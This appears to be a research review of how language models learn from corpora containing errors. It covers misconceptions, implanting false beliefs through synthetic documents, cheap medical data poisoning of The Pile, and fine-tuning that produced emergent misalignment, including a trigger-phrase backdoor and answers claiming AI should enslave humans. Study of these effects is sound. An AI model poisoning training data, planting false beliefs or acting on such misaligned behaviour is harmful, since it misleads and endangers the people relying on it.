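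A further experiment used models with 418 million to 3 billion weights. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, of which the corpus contained one. The correct solution's share was about 5 points above half in the comparison runs, but fell to 7 points below half when the models could learn to predict which wrong solution the corpus would contain. (The correct solution was still likelier than that particular wrong one, because the other wrong solutions took some of the probability.)

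The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Models of every size preferred the correct solution in this case, the largest by 55.6% to 44.4%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The result suggests that predictability isn't the only thing that matters, and that we can't assume all consistent errors will survive training equally well.

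### Common misconceptions

People write down many false beliefs that they share. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues used the questions to separate two causes of false answers. When asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, GPT-3 answered 14,812. A model that learned its corpus better would presumably make fewer mistakes like that. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write this, so a model that learned its corpus better might say it more often. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood.

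The best model in the main tests was the largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The scoring counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying nothing useful, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. The researchers had also discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. However, larger models also did worse than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. The same pattern appeared in a second family of models, which hadn't been used to choose the questions.

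The control questions are the best evidence that the models were imitating misconceptions. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on the edited questions, so the form of the questions hadn't misled them, though the researchers accept that some of the original questions might exploit other weaknesses.

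*TruthfulQA* became a standard example of larger models performing worse, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a survey of such cases, classed it as unwanted imitation of the training text. But in January 2025 the benchmark's creators published an update, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance. Part of the improvement comes from post-training aimed at truthfulness. Scores also seem to rise with size among recent base models, although the creators are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers.

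Larger base models did not keep getting worse, which suggests that better prediction doesn't always mean more faithful repetition of popular myths. One possible reason is that the web also contains many pages that debunk these myths, and a larger model may be better at recognising when a question calls for one. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so pre-training alone evidently doesn't make a model favour the truth over the myth.

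Some of the later scores may also be too high. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could theoretically score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of such shortcuts, found that 25% of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one, matched where possible for format and length. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the creators take as a sign that models weren't exploiting the extra wrong options. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% on the new version and at most 20% on the old one.

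### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can more easily add a falsehood of their own to a model than remove a popular myth from a web-sized corpus and retrain the model to see what changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, added 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested how thoroughly a model had absorbed each one.

For each claim (for example, that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F), the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on the mixture. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

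The fine-tuned model used the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned it. When asked to write code for a smart oven, it set the oven too hot. The claim also affected its estimates of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The model usually kept to the claim even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. More reasoning didn't do much to correct the error either. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B sometimes recalled that 350°F is the usual advice and still settled on 450°F.

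How well a falsehood took hold depended on what else the model knew. The researchers sorted the claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in its corpus contradicted
- earlier events that were false but conceivable
- subtle technical errors, such as a wrong explanation of how Roman concrete repairs itself
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

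Models learned egregious errors least robustly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept the correct law as well and used one or the other depending on the task.

The internal evidence is similar. Ordinary truth probes, of the kind discussed earlier, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then trained probes to tell true from false across these and 20 untouched subjects. On subjects left out of their training, the probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point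 out that even a successful probe may have detected a quirk of the synthetic documents rather than a sign of disbelief.

Claims given in a prompt also affected the model's answers on related tasks, and the ordinary probes again classified them as true, but the model held them less firmly and often gave them up in an argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine prompting with training by training a model on documents that agreed with whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than a prompt alone, but under sustained push-back the model still gave way more readily than one fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single false claim.

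These experiments show that a model can learn a false claim well enough to apply it to new tasks, which is the fourth test for a concept in the first section. They also show that the damage can be limited. A model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F still has the concepts of an oven, a recipe and a temperature, and applies them competently to the wrong number. But half of the fine-tuning data supported the same claim, and the fine-tuning came after all of the model's other training. A falsehood scattered through a pre-training corpus would be mixed with everything else from the start, so it might have less effect.

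### A thousandth of a percent

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put falsehoods into pre-training data instead. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public corpus for training language models, with AI-written medical misinformation. Replacing only 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more likely to produce medical errors.

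In the vaccine experiment, that share was one million of 100 billion tokens, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The researchers needed 2,000 articles, which they generated for about $5, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

Such a small share can have an effect because a model mostly learns about vaccines from text about vaccines. If 0.01% of a corpus dealt with a subject, replacing that text with errors in just 0.001% of the corpus would change a tenth of what the model read about the subject. In the court corpus, the 100 wrong verdicts are 10% of all verdicts but 80% of those on careless local employers. To estimate how much harm an error might do, a developer should therefore compare the erroneous documents with other documents on the same question, not with the whole corpus.

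The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. The poison may have left most of their medical knowledge intact, which would fit an increase of only 4.8%, or the benchmarks may have rarely covered the poisoned subjects. A developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed the problem in either case. Comparing the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that method needs a trusted record of the right answers, which a doubtful corpus often lacks.

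The study did not test whether the models had lost any concept. In a summary, the hospital NYU Langone says the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but they altered a corpus called The Pile, so the result does not measure those two models.

### Sources who write about what they know

A model can still learn the right answer when most writers share the same error, if the writers who know better write enough about the subject. In the previous section, ten specialists guessed at random outside their own subjects, so the right answer was always the most common. Suppose instead that the nine who aren't lawyers all share the same misconception about a point of law. If everyone writes about it equally often, the right answer makes up only 10% of the text on that point. But lawyers write about law far more than other people do. If the lawyer writes 20 times as much on the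 point as each of the others, the right answer makes up 20/29 of the text, or about 69%, and a model that picks the most likely answer gets it right.

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and prove a condition for it with two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) be *a*'s expected score on question *x*, and let *g*ₐ(*x*) be the share of the text on that question that *a* wrote. A perfectly trained model gives the weighted average of the two experts' answers, so its advantage over *a*, averaged over all questions, is

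E[ *g*_b(*x*) × (*r*_b(*x*) − *r*ₐ(*x*)) ]

and its advantage over *b* is the same with the letters swapped. To outperform both experts, both advantages must be positive. Adding them gives

E[ (*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) × (*g*ₐ(*x*) − *g*_b(*x*)) ] > 0

In words, each expert must tend to write more where he or she is the better of the two.

For example, a lawyer might be right 90% of the time about law and 30% of the time about medicine, and a doctor the reverse. If there are equally many questions about each subject, both are right 60% of the time overall.

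| Share of the text on each subject written by its expert | Average accuracy of a model sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time on both subjects, the doctor were right 30% of the time, and the lawyer wrote 80% of the text, the condition would hold. But the model would be right only 78% of the time, less often than the lawyer.

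To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues divided their network of invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert a different level of accuracy in each area. Overall, an expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting called α controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy *s* in an area wrote down a fact from that area with probability

α*s* + (1 − α)

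At α = 0.9, an expert who was right 95% of the time in an area wrote down 95.5% of the facts that came up there, and one who was right 5% of the time wrote down 14.5%. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on a million of the resulting paragraphs. With enough experts and a high enough α, the model completed nearly all the facts correctly.

They present this as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but it may be a weaker test of that claim than it sounds. The experts' false beliefs were again random. If they were drawn separately for each expert, the errors would have been largely independent, and the experts' choice of subjects would have mattered less.

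The condition is also a reason for caution about real corpora, because people with strong misconceptions often write about them at length. If people who wrongly fear vaccines write more about vaccines than doctors do, selection favours the misconception.

### Kinds of writer

Skill selection doesn't require the model to identify reliable writers, because they produce more of the text. A model that can infer who is writing, as in the second section, can instead learn both a popular myth and its correction, associating the myth with casual writers and the correction with specialists. Even if the myth is more common, the model will then give the correction in the right context.

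In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested how this might work for truth in general. A corpus has too many writers for a model to learn about each one. But writers who tend to be truthful may share features such as a formal style or agreement with one another. If so, a model could group them into one "truthful persona" and apply it to a writer even on subjects it has never seen that writer discuss.

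They offered two observations in support. A probe could predict from a model's activity, before it started to answer, whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions also made it more truthful on unrelated ones. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. The probe might have detected questions that are likely to prompt a myth as an answer, and the fine-tuning might have taught the model to be cautious.

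Their experiment with artificial data is more informative. Simulated writers did arithmetic with invented operators, each with its own beliefs about what the operators meant. Models trained on this text could extend truthfulness to new cases only when the truthful writers shared something that set them apart as a group. So even if the hypothesis is right, it gives no reason to expect truthfulness to generalize from a corpus in which reliable and unreliable writers look the same. In the court corpus, the judge who favours employers would have to differ from the others in some way that shows in the opinions.

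In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They gave well-known people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements about who each alias referred to. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, which agreed with the statements carrying one tag and contradicted those carrying the other. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but without questions and answers. When they asked the model about the new aliases, its answers relied more on statements with the tag that had matched the answers earlier.

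Nothing in the second stage showed which statements were true, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the tags. This matters for a corpus with doubtful outcomes because a source's record on some questions can affect how much a model takes from it on others. But the result comes from fine-tuning on artificial statements. When Slocum and colleagues later varied how credible the sources of their synthetic documents appeared, it made little difference to how deeply the model absorbed the false claim.

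The two results don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on the tags alongside evidence of which one was reliable. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, documents with more and less credible sources all supported the same claim, so the fine-tuning data gave no evidence that some sources were more reliable than others. A model may learn to rely on a source only if the training data shows that the source has been right, and not just that it seems respectable.

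### What bad answers reveal about their author

If models infer what kind of writer produced a text, they could also learn about a writer from a set of wrong answers. An experiment on program code suggests that a model can infer a surprising amount this way.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Yet the fine-tuned model's answers to open questions unrelated to programming sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

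Two comparisons help to explain the result. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another model was fine-tuned on much the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model also behaved normally, though only what the code implied about the assistant had changed.

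Wrong advice has a similar effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each kind of advice made the models behave badly on other subjects. Researchers at OpenAI found the same with incorrect advice in several fields, including health and law (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

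The OpenAI study also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that had become stronger in the misaligned ones. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

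On one reading, the wrong answers taught the models a concept of the kind of author who would give such answers, rather than a concept in medicine or code. By the four tests, the evidence for this is unusually complete. The models represented this kind of author, their output depended on the representation, and they applied it to subjects that the fine-tuning never covered. But the wrong answers may not have taught the concept. The pattern already responded to dubious characters before fine-tuning, so pre-training had probably supplied the concept, and fine-tuning on the wrong answers only selected which character the model played.

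The simplest alternative explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that post-training added. The comparison with the security class counts against this, and so does the OpenAI researchers' finding that the effect also appears in models without safety training.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), by several of the researchers behind *Model Organisms*, offers a better rival explanation. The researchers trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general. This general solution achieved a lower loss for the same amount of change in the weights and was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. On this account, the model becomes generally bad because that is the easiest way to learn to give bad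 medical advice, and we don't need to suppose that it has inferred anything about an author. But the two accounts may be compatible. Becoming generally bad could be easy because pre-training had already built a representation of people who are generally bad.

Harmless errors make it easier to tell the accounts apart, since there is no reason they would make a model generally bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes answered as though it were the 19th century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. These answers make sense if the model had inferred when the author was writing, but they are hard to explain as a general decline in its good behaviour.

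All of these experiments fine-tuned models on data in which a single assistant gave every answer, so the errors could only be a trait of that assistant. A pre-training corpus has many writers, and a model can attribute each error to the one who made it. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested something close to this by training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then behaved badly on other subjects when the phrase was present and normally when it wasn't. A model trained on the court corpus might likewise keep the biased judge's verdicts separate from other judges' verdicts, as long as it can tell which opinions are his. If it can't, or if someone later fine-tunes it on his opinions alone, it could learn that judges in general favour employers, and apply that to contract or evidence cases he never heard.

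## Should doubtful documents be kept, removed or labelled?

If a developer doubts some documents in a corpus but can't correct them, the developer can remove them, keep them as they are, or keep them with a label that sets them apart.

Suppose a screening program flags 80 of the 100 wrong verdicts in the court corpus and 90 of the 900 right ones. If the developer removes every flagged opinion, 20 of the remaining 830 verdicts are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. But she also loses 90 opinions with right verdicts, and these may well be the unusual ones that would have taught the model most. If she labels the flagged opinions instead, a model can learn from the facts and reasoning in all 1,000 and make separate predictions for each label. When prompted with the label for unflagged opinions, it would also be wrong about 2.4% of the time.

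Neither treatment corrects the program's mistakes. If all 100 errors concern careless local employers, the screening leaves 20 wrong verdicts and at most 25 right ones on that question, so at least 44% of the remaining verdicts are wrong.

### What filters gain and lose

Most filters don't check whether a document is accurate. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on versions of two public corpora that differed in filtering, age or sources. Their quality filter scored each document by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter used a classifier trained on readers' ratings of online comments. They fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering tasks, so any consistent difference between the models came from pre-training.

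| Filter applied to the C4 corpus | Text kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest quality filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Stricter quality filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | −3.1% |
| Lightest toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Stricter toxicity filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% |
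| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may hurt scores partly because it leaves less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed about as much text improved the scores. The models trained on data most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models best at recognising it were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

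The quality filter measures style, so a polished article that repeats a popular misconception would probably pass. It also gave low scores to academic and biomedical text, so a strict version might remove useful specialist writing. Yet light filtering improved answers in those two fields more than in most other fields, while answers to questions about books got worse at every level of filtering. The score was therefore a poor guide to which documents could be removed without harming the model's performance.

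Removing a whole source can hurt a model's performance in unexpected areas. When Longpre and colleagues removed general web pages from The Pile, scores on academic questions fell by 5.9%, but they rose by 2.2% when the team removed the academic papers instead. The web pages made up a larger share of the corpus, but they also seem to have covered much of the same material.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that models did better when trained on DCLM, a subset of a web corpus selected by a quality classifier, than on the corpus itself. But when they used the same classifier again to keep the best 70% of a pool of DCLM text, the average score on ten tasks rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this second gain may be noise. Filtering helps with raw web text, but a developer can't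 expect the same improvement each time she repeats it.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to control

Filtering can also remove the examples a model needs to learn what the unwanted text is like. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxic text. (Three of them also wrote the definition of a learned world model in the first section.)

Their explanation starts from superposition, the crowding of representations that made the taxi model lose track of its position. They measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. If two features have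 a similarity of 0.8, pushing a model's activity along one also moves it 0.8 times as far along the other. This makes it hard to suppress a rare feature without disturbing something else.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion tokens of relatively clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each copy's data. Linear probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The clearer difference was that the 25% model had more attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, that supported very accurate probes.

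To reduce toxicity after training, Li and colleagues steered the 30 best heads away from the direction the probes had found. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| 4chan text | Steering | Toxigen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
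| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering. The advantage was less consistent at higher strengths. The 4chan model with medium steering had a similar loss to the clean model with strong steering, but was much less toxic on the first set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the second. The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the data, though the researchers don't expect the same figure to suit other models.

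Ordinary post-training gave mixed results. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 on the first set of prompts, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After fine-tuning on good examples alone, the model with 4chan text scored 37.6 and the clean model scored 39.3.

This is good evidence that a concept can become easier to control when the corpus contains more examples of it. The result may not apply to wrong verdicts, which are harder to recognise from their wording than toxic posts are. Keeping the 100 wrong verdicts might help a model represent judicial error, but only if something in the opinions distinguishes them from correct verdicts.

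### Tags for good and bad text

A developer can also supply that distinction herself through conditional training, in which she puts a tag before each piece of text to mark it as good or bad. She trains the model on all of the text and later prompts it with the good tag. With tags, the model can learn *p*(next | text, good) and *p*(next | text, bad) separately, instead of the single average that a standard model learns.

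In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method with filtering and several others. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. For toxicity, they tagged every sentence according to a classifier's score. Text from the standard model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the tagged model. The tagged model did about as well as the standard one on other language tasks.

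Filtering reduced unwanted text almost as much as tagging did, and was better at making models follow a style guide for Python code. But in two of the three experiments, those on code style and on personal information such as email addresses, it moved the model's predictions further from those of a much more capable model. The more capable model was Codex, which writes program code, for code style and GPT-3 for personal information. Korbak and colleagues treat the larger gap as a loss of general ability. The measure isn't ideal, since a model can differ from a more capable one without being worse, and the filtered code model came closest to the standard one at writing working programs.

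Korbak and colleagues also tried training models to make bad text less likely, rather than to predict it under a tag. This worked well for toxicity but helped only slightly with the other two problems, and the model trained this way against toxicity did badly on other tasks. This may be because the bad text still contained much ordinary language that the model needed to learn.

All three experiments dealt with problems that a program can detect in the text itself. Korbak and colleagues also hoped to address falsehoods, but no program can tag false statements as reliably as it can find badly formatted code. For doubtful outcomes, conditional training is therefore limited by the accuracy of the judgements used to assign the tags.

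### Source names as labels

Labelling a document with its source takes less work than labelling it as doubtful, because nobody has to judge it. Gao and colleagues put the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%. They trained the model to predict the documents but not the names. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way reached an average score of 56.7 on ten tasks after 160 billion tokens, while a standard model needed 240 billion.

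When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7, so the benefit came from learning which documents came from the same source, not from knowing that Wikipedia, for example, is respectable. The final training stage without names was essential, because a model that always had names in training scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

Users can also gain some control over the model's answers by beginning the prompt with the name of a website. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of 4chan. Even the name of an invented quiz site could improve its answers.

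In the court corpus, the judge's name could serve the same purpose. Suppose one group of judges tried 100 of the 125 careless local employers and let them all off, while another group tried the other 25 and held them all liable. Without names or any other clue to the judge, a model should give liability a probability of 0.2 in such cases. If the documents name the judge, the model can learn a probability near 0 for the first group and near 1 for the second. The developer doesn't have to decide which group is right until she chooses a name for the prompt. If she leaves the name out, she should expect a probability close to 0.2 again.

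This example goes beyond the evidence, because Gao and colleagues measured general performance, not whether names help a model separate true claims from false ones. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, leaves open whether such labels help in every case. Models can sometimes learn a source's reliability from its record without deliberate labels, as the previous section described, but a label makes the source easier to identify.

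Labels can also reduce the harm from text that is merely useless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information each model stored per weight. Useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens, and each of their facts appeared 100 times during training. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once.

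This junk reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by as much as a factor of 20, but by only a factor of 2 when the researchers put the same marker before every useful biography. When each fact appeared 300 times with the marker, capacity matched that of models trained on 100 appearances without junk. Without the marker, capacity was still slightly lower after 1,000 appearances.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can identify which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them. When the junk consisted of the same 1,000 biographies repeated, it did no harm. The damage therefore seems to come from a constant supply of new details that look worth remembering, which may also be why it was so much worse than the damage from random tokens described earlier. But the junk never contradicted the useful biographies, so this experiment concerns competition for a model's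 capacity and provides little evidence about conflicting verdicts.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Some documents contain their own labels, because the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. In another paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such documents are better training data than error-free ones. They used artificial school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on. They inserted these false starts into correct solutions and followed each with a marker that meant "go back".

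Accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 94% when each step in the training solutions had a 50% chance of a false start. The models with and without false starts trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with them trained on fewer problems. Excluding the false starts from the loss, which might seem necessary to stop the model from imitating them, made no difference.

Models trained with a 20% chance of a false start made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem. Correct steps were much more common than mistakes in the training data, so a model that chose likely continuations usually avoided the mistakes, as with other independent errors. The corrections also gave the model examples of how to recover from a mistake, which error-free solutions don't contain.

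A model trained only on perfect solutions contained some information about its own mistakes. A probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, but it caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Having the model retry whenever the probe detected a mistake raised accuracy only to about 80%, so detecting an error and correcting it are evidently different skills.

Ye and colleagues also found a cheap way to produce the training data. They took a later step from a correct solution and inserted it too early as the mistake, which worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors. Real corpora contain far fewer immediate corrections, since people usually delete their mistakes. (Overruled cases are the nearest legal equivalent.)

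### Reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with concept learning. The study trained transformers from scratch on problems, each with a trace of the intermediate steps followed by the solution. A formal solver could check both the trace and the solution. Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached the right solution after writing an invalid trace.

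Other models learned from corrupted traces, in which the steps were unrelated to the accompanying problem. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike the ones in training.

If models had improved by learning the method in the correct traces, unrelated traces should have helped much less, so at least part of the improvement must have another cause. Writing any intermediate text may help by giving a model more computation before it has to answer. The result weakens the report's earlier idea that a model could learn a method from sound reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on how people interpret such traces, argues more generally that little concrete evidence supports treating them as a model's reasoning.

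However, the corrupted documents still had correct solutions. A model could have learned the relevant concept from those and used it internally while writing meaningless steps. The result is a reason not to infer that a model has a concept from the reasoning it writes, or from higher accuracy after training on worked examples, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent. It also doesn't cover the opposite case, an opinion with good reasoning and a wrong verdict. A researcher could test that case by training one model on sound reasoning with wrong verdicts and another on unrelated reasoning with the same verdicts, then comparing how quickly each learns to apply the concept of reasonable care in a new task.

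### What post-training can repair

Post-training works best when the model already represents what the developer wants to change. Post-training made the 4chan models much less toxic, and in the previous section's experiments on misaligned models, a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. But the model may still be capable of the unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can bring the toxic behaviour back, even by accident.

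It also matters when the feedback starts. When Korbak and colleagues used feedback throughout pre-training, the score for personal information in the model's text fell to 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 when they used feedback only for the second half, and 0.0023 when they used it only for about the last tenth.

Post-training is less effective at supplying what pre-training left out. Ye and colleagues couldn't use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small number of trainable weights, to teach a model to correct its mistakes. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but took at least as much compute as pre-training on the corrections would have. Allen-Zhu and Li describe earlier work in which models memorised biographies that always had the same wording, but even after fine-tuning could answer questions about almost none of the facts in them.

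Outdated documents cause a similar problem. Longpre and colleagues pre-trained models on web text collected up to different years, then fine-tuned them on tasks from particular years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pre-training data and the test, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test. They fell by about 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test. Recent fine-tuning data therefore helped but didn't fully make up for old pre-training data.

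Post-training also needs a reliable source of correct answers. If lawyers judge the facts of each case without seeing the verdict, their answers could teach a model to stop favouring local employers. But if the developer instead rewards the model for matching the recorded verdicts, she teaches it the judges' bias again.

The best treatment depends on whether the errors tend in the same direction and whether anything in the documents reveals them. A developer can find out by asking experts to check a sample, then looking for errors that cluster by writer or by type of case. The types in the table can overlap, because a shared error may also have an identifiable source.

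| Type of error | Treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Keep the documents if there are many writers, and sample at a low temperature | Fairly strong: models outperformed weak chess players and simulated experts in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Abreu and colleagues |
| Shared | Correct or remove the errors, or add enough sound documents on the same question | Indirect: Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct solutions over a consistent false rule |
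| Marked by source | Keep the documents and put the source's name or a tag before each one | Good for toxicity in the study by Korbak and colleagues and for general performance in the one by Gao and colleagues, but neither tested false outcomes |
| Unmarked | Have experts judge the cases without seeing the outcomes, then correct or label the documents | Weak: the filters that Longpre and colleagues tested don't measure accuracy, and no experiment described here tested expert labels on outcomes like these |

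## What does the case of legal text show?

Court opinions suit this question because they contain reasons as well as verdicts, and some of the verdicts are wrong. The 1,000 negligence opinions in earlier sections are invented, but John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, built a research agenda in 2022 and 2023 around teaching models legal concepts from court opinions.

### Learning a standard from court opinions

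*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance the right action for an AI system in every situation. Legislators and people who sign contracts face the same problem, and the law deals with it partly through standards, which are looser than rules. In *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data*, Nay gives the example of a driver who obeys a 60 mph speed limit and so gets a passenger to hospital too late to save their life. A standard of reasonable driving would allow for the emergency, and courts work out what "reasonable" means one dispute at a time.

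Nay's main example is fiduciary duty, which binds people who act on someone else's behalf, such as investment advisers and company directors. It consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. An adviser who steers a client into an expensive fund because it pays him a commission breaks the duty of loyalty, even if their contract never mentioned commissions. Nay thinks that training a model on court opinions about such breaches could teach it "the general concepts of a fiduciary standard". A client could then tell an AI adviser to act as her fiduciary instead of trying to list everything it mustn't do.

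In one method Nay suggests, pre-training on court opinions, regulators' guidance and similar documents would first teach a model what counts as correct and incorrect fiduciary behaviour in many settings. Feedback from the person it serves would then act as a contract. He doesn't expect lawyers to label enough examples by hand to train a large model, so their labels would mainly be for checking what it had learned. He also hopes that if models come to represent legal concepts internally, researchers will be able to see how a model uses them.

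This is close to Sutskever's claim, applied to law. A model that learns from enough judgments is supposed to pick up the standard behind them. The model needs the concept only in the limited sense used here, because Nay wants people to keep making the law and models only to apply it.

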